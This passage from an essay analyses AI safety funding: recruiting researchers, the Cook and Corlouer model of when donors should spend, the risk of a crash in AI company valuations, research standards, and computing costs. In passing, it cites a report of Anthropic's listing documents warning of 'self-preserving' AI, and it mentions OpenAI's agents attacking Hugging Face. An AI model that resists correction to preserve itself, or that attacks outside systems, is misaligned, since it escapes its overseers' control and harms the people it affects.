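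Recruiting from other fields is the quickest way to get senior researchers. Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute aims to have 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by September 2027. A hundred would be about a sixth of the technical staff McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. These recruits already know how to do research and perhaps how to supervise it. But they may not know which questions matter for alignment, so someone who does would have to spend time guiding them. They could also drift towards problems that are mathematically interesting but have little to do with the safety of real systems.

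The value of training the field's own juniors for senior posts depends on how much time is left before dangerous AI arrives. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, explains that it is best to start building a field and its skills early, because the benefits accumulate, while work on a particular danger may go better later, when researchers can see the danger more clearly. Spending four years turning a junior into a research lead is worthwhile if dangerous AI is ten years away, but recruiting an experienced professor makes more sense if it is two years away.

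### Spending now or later

Donors face the same choice with their money. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a model to estimate how fast donors should spend it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

The model treats all donors to AI safety as a single funder, who chooses how much to spend each year on research and how much on influence over the companies and governments developing AI. Money it doesn't spend earns a return. In simplified form, the model has four parts:

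- Change in money = return on savings − spending on research − spending on influence
- Change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − 3% of existing research
- Preparedness = a weighted combination of research and influence
- Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (preparedness − threshold)))

The last line describes an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness makes a large difference near the threshold, but little when the field is far below it or already almost certain to succeed. The number k sets how steep the curve is, and a harder problem has a higher threshold. For each year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives that year by the chance that the field is ready. It gives slightly less weight to success in later years, because another disaster might come first. Cook and Corlouer then searched for the spending plan with the highest total across all years. The table gives the average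 share of its money that the funder would spend each year between 2022 and 2030 under this plan.

| | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6% to 8% | 5% to 9% |

Each date is a median, the year by which the funder thinks AGI is as likely as not. The bottom row has ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures for the same case in different places. They thought donors were spending at most 3% a year, so donors would need to spend more in nearly every case.

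Shorter timelines raise the best rate of spending because money left over when AGI arrives can no longer help, and savings have less time to grow. The effect is largest when safety is hard. A funder with decades to wait can let its money grow until it can afford the level of spending where each extra dollar helps most, but a funder with only a few years has to spend now and hope to reach that level.

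The model's figures deserve little trust. It has about 40 adjustable numbers, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, sometimes no longer. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* noticed that spending peaked after the most likely year for AGI, and wondered whether this counted against the model. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a different model, which it calls wrong but perhaps still useful, in which the best spending rate stays at or below 5% even with short timelines. Both models support spending faster when timelines are shorter, but a funder could not use either to set a budget.

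One of the most important inputs, the estimated AI safety budget, also soon became outdated. Cook and Corlouer based it on a pool of wealth that was more than half Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion, and they published on 24 October 2022, 18 days before FTX went bankrupt. In their model, halving the budget lowers the chance of success from 32% to 22%. A much poorer funder should also save a larger share of what it has left, because it is further from the steep part of the curve.

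Saving would make a funding shortage worse for researchers. In the model, saving can be the better choice because research loses only 3% of its value a year, whether or not anyone funds it. But that stock of research includes skilled researchers, many of whom would leave during a long funding gap. Cook and Corlouer also assume that money always brings the same returns, though they acknowledge that funders had too little capacity to assess projects and that this could improve.

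Their formula can still give a rough estimate of how much research is lost when funding is unstable. Doubling a year's spending adds only 23% to the research it produces (2^0.3 = 1.23), so extra money in a good year adds less research than the same money would in a bad year. By this formula, spending $180 million in one year and $20 million in the next produces about 10% less research than spending $100 million in each. Spending all $200 million in the first year produces 38% less than the even split. The true loss is probably larger, because the formula leaves out the cost of finding and training replacements for people who leave.

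Donors have sped up since 2022. A comparison in Transformer implies that Dustin Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion in early 2026. If all of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit that year came from him, it would be about 10% of his wealth. The rate would be higher under the model's definition, because only part of his money is for AI safety. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, had another reason for giving early. He expected Anthropic's staff to donate large sums after the company went public. Assuming they do, his own donations would be worth more before then.

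### A crash in the value of AI companies

In November 2026, Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He had written his questions for a strategy meeting in October and collected comments from about five people. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude, but said their own guess would have been higher. If a 10% chance applied to every two-year period, someone starting a six-year doctorate would have a 27% chance of seeing at least one crash before finishing.

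The next table shows how an 80% fall would affect the largest sums. The lower figure for OpenAI's foundation comes from Dwarkesh's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, and the higher one is the estimate given earlier.

| | Before | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges at $1.5 trillion, ignoring dilution | $151 billion | $30 billion |
| The same pledges, valued from their actual shares on 23 November | $118 billion | $24 billion |
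| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $15 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $180 billion to $220 billion | $36 billion to $44 billion |

The amounts left would still be much larger than what AI safety receives today, but organisations could get into trouble by planning for the larger sums. If the founders gave 5% of their pledges to AI safety over 20 years, a crash from the offer price would cut the yearly amount from $280 million to $56 million. An organisation that had hired on the expectation of the higher amount would have to dismiss most of its staff, and the share price would have to rise fivefold before funding returned to its earlier level.

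The crash would also hurt donors who have never worked at an AI company. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of money in AI. Many ordinary investors do too, since AI has driven much of the recent rise in the stock market, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Some Anthropic employees told one of Chen's commenters that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, though the commenter wasn't sure they were right.

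Many of the safety researchers who don't depend on donors work for AI companies, which would be in trouble at the same time. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s $2 trillion IPO warns of ‘self-preserving’ AI and data center backlash* reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025 and $80 billion in the first half of 2026, and that the company warned of further losses in its listing documents. A company losing that much needs new money from investors, who would be reluctant to provide it in a crash. TechRadar also reports that the STAR50, a Chinese index of technology shares, fell 40% in four months, which is half the fall Chen asked about, in a sixth of the time.

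A crash could also weaken the nonprofits that check the companies' safety work, just as the companies looked for savings in their own safety teams. Stan notes, for example, that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, depends on funding from Coefficient Giving.

Researchers who lose a grant can usually fall back on engineering jobs, but a technology crash would reduce those too. The downturn in 2023 also led some engineers to move into alignment. One reader of *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* left Waymo, a self-driving car company, after layoffs increased the remaining staff's work, and ended up in alignment research. Another left Amazon because of layoffs there and because the release of GPT-4 made safety work seem more urgent. They were moving into alignment just as grants became scarce. These are only two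 cases, but many more engineers could do the same in a larger downturn.

Donors can protect some of the money by selling shares early and holding cash or safe bonds. Selling a tenth of the Anthropic founders' pledged shares at the offer price would raise about $11 billion. If all of that went to AI safety, which nobody has promised, it would pay for six years of giving at the level expected for 2026. But most of the founders' shares are under a lockup, so the price could fall before the founders can sell. Donors who put the proceeds into other technology shares would still be exposed to a crash. Early sales also wouldn't protect jobs at AI companies or the engineering jobs that researchers fall back on.

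Cook and Corlouer's figures suggest a reason to sell even if the shares are as likely to rise as to fall. In their model, having 50% less money lowers the chance of success from 31.7% to 21.9%, while having 50% more raises it to only 38.6%. An even gamble between the two gives an average chance of 30.3%, which is lower than the 31.7% from keeping the original sum.

The best argument for keeping AI shares is that they may do well when money for safety is most useful. If AI progresses quickly, both the shares and the danger will probably rise. A stall would leave donors with less money but might give researchers more time. For this reason, one of Chen's commenters wondered whether a crash would matter much. But share prices can also collapse while AI keeps advancing. Chen gives the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. Donors whose wealth came from Anthropic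 would lose much of it, but the danger would remain.

A 10% chance of a crash is a reason for programmes to hold money for the months after training before they admit a group, but hardly a reason to stop training people. A programme with 120 fellows would need $3.6 million to promise each a six-month stipend at the LTFF's old median. If it could raise only half of that, it could admit 60 fellows.

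### Could too much money lower research standards?

In the 2023 debate about funding, John Wentworth imagined a government putting $100 billion into alignment. He expected that projects about alignment in name only would soon make up more than 90% of the field. He worried most about the effect on existing researchers, because he thought a field's typical researchers decide which work becomes popular, whatever its best researchers think. He gave the example of psychology, where weak studies spread for years because most psychologists didn't know enough statistics to recognise them. In the alignment field he imagined, typical researchers would soon be judging grant applications and training newcomers by standards unrelated to whether the work was useful.

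Other readers objected. One pointed out that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, a fairly small field, and thought more money would still help. Another said that machine learning makes good progress even though it is huge and, as far as he knew, largely publicly funded. Its top conferences reject about three-quarters of the papers they receive. A third argued that secure public posts were probably one of the main reasons for France's success in mathematics, where it had 13 of the 66 Fields Medals, compared with 15 for the far larger United States.

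Wentworth replied to the comparison with machine learning that alignment gets much less feedback. Trials eventually show whether a cancer drug works, but no experiment today can show whether a method would control a system far more capable than any that exists. Areas with quick feedback might grow while the most dangerous problems got little attention. Another reader made a similar point about mathematics. Colleagues can check the mathematics in an alignment paper, as they can check any proof, but they may be unable to tell whether it is relevant to real AI systems.

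AI safety is expected to receive about $1.8 billion in 2026, less than 2% of Wentworth's $100 billion, so the reply about size is still somewhat convincing. Contrary to the warning, Zvi also found more good applications as the field grew, although he is one assessor and was short of time.

However, the number of newcomers may matter more than the amount of money. If half of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026 stayed in the field, there would be about as many of them as everyone McAleese counted in 2025. The typical researcher would then have roughly a year's experience, and there would be too few experienced people to correct the newcomers. That could happen long before funding reached $100 billion.

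Some researchers think the field already rewards the wrong work. Braun (2026) complains in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and grants discourage ambitious research. A reader replied that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works from its internal parts, had probably been bad for the field because it took talented people away from better work. The reader also thought the area's ambitious spirit had made the research worse. Braun and the reader disagree about ambition, but both think many capable people have ended up working on the wrong problems.

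If Wentworth is right, programmes should admit people no faster than experienced researchers can teach them and review their work. If the reply about size is right, the field can take many more people, though they will still need supervisors. In either case, funders could reduce the risk by paying experienced researchers to review others' work and publish their criticisms. Reviewing takes time from their own projects, but a generation of researchers with poor judgement would be worse for the field.

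### If money buys computing instead of people

All of these plans assume that more money for alignment means more jobs for people. The money could instead pay for AI systems that do much of the research, as Resolution plans to do.

Some funding already comes only as computing credits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service. The maximum is more than the LTFF's median six-month stipend, but credits can't cover living expenses, so an independent researcher who received the full amount would still need a second funder, savings or a job.

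Computing costs can reduce the number of posts even if AI replaces nobody. Anthropic's fellows get roughly $15,000 a month for computing on top of their pay. If an ordinary post costs $150,000 a year, adding computing at that rate brings the total to $330,000. A budget of $90 million would pay for 600 researchers without computing but only about 270 with it. A training programme that divided the budget by salaries alone would prepare more than twice as many people as the field could employ.

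AI's effect on demand for researchers depends on what AI systems can do. They might run experiments well but still need people to choose the questions and notice when a result is wrong. In that case, training programmes should shrink their beginner courses and spend more on each person who stays. But researchers have usually learned judgement by doing the routine work, so programmes would need another way to teach it.

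AI systems might instead make researchers so productive that funders want to hire more of them. If a $330,000 post produced twice as much research as a $150,000 post used to, a funder would still pay slightly more for each unit of research. With three times as much, each unit would cost less than before, and the funder might increase its budget. Programmes could then keep growing, as long as the field had enough supervisors.

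If AI could also choose the questions and check the answers, there would be little reason to train more researchers. Donors might then do best to save money and spend it on computing when those systems arrived. Cook and Corlouer model a version of this, in which funders learn that AGI is six months away and spend 10% of their money on last-minute work. In their example, this raises the chance of success by 36%. But funders would have to recognise the moment, and they would need experienced people who could tell whether the AI's research was good.

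Short training programmes are the easiest to adjust. A three-month fellowship can halve its next intake if employers start buying computing power instead of hiring junior staff. A university that admits doctoral students has to support them for years, and they will enter a job market that nobody could predict when they applied.
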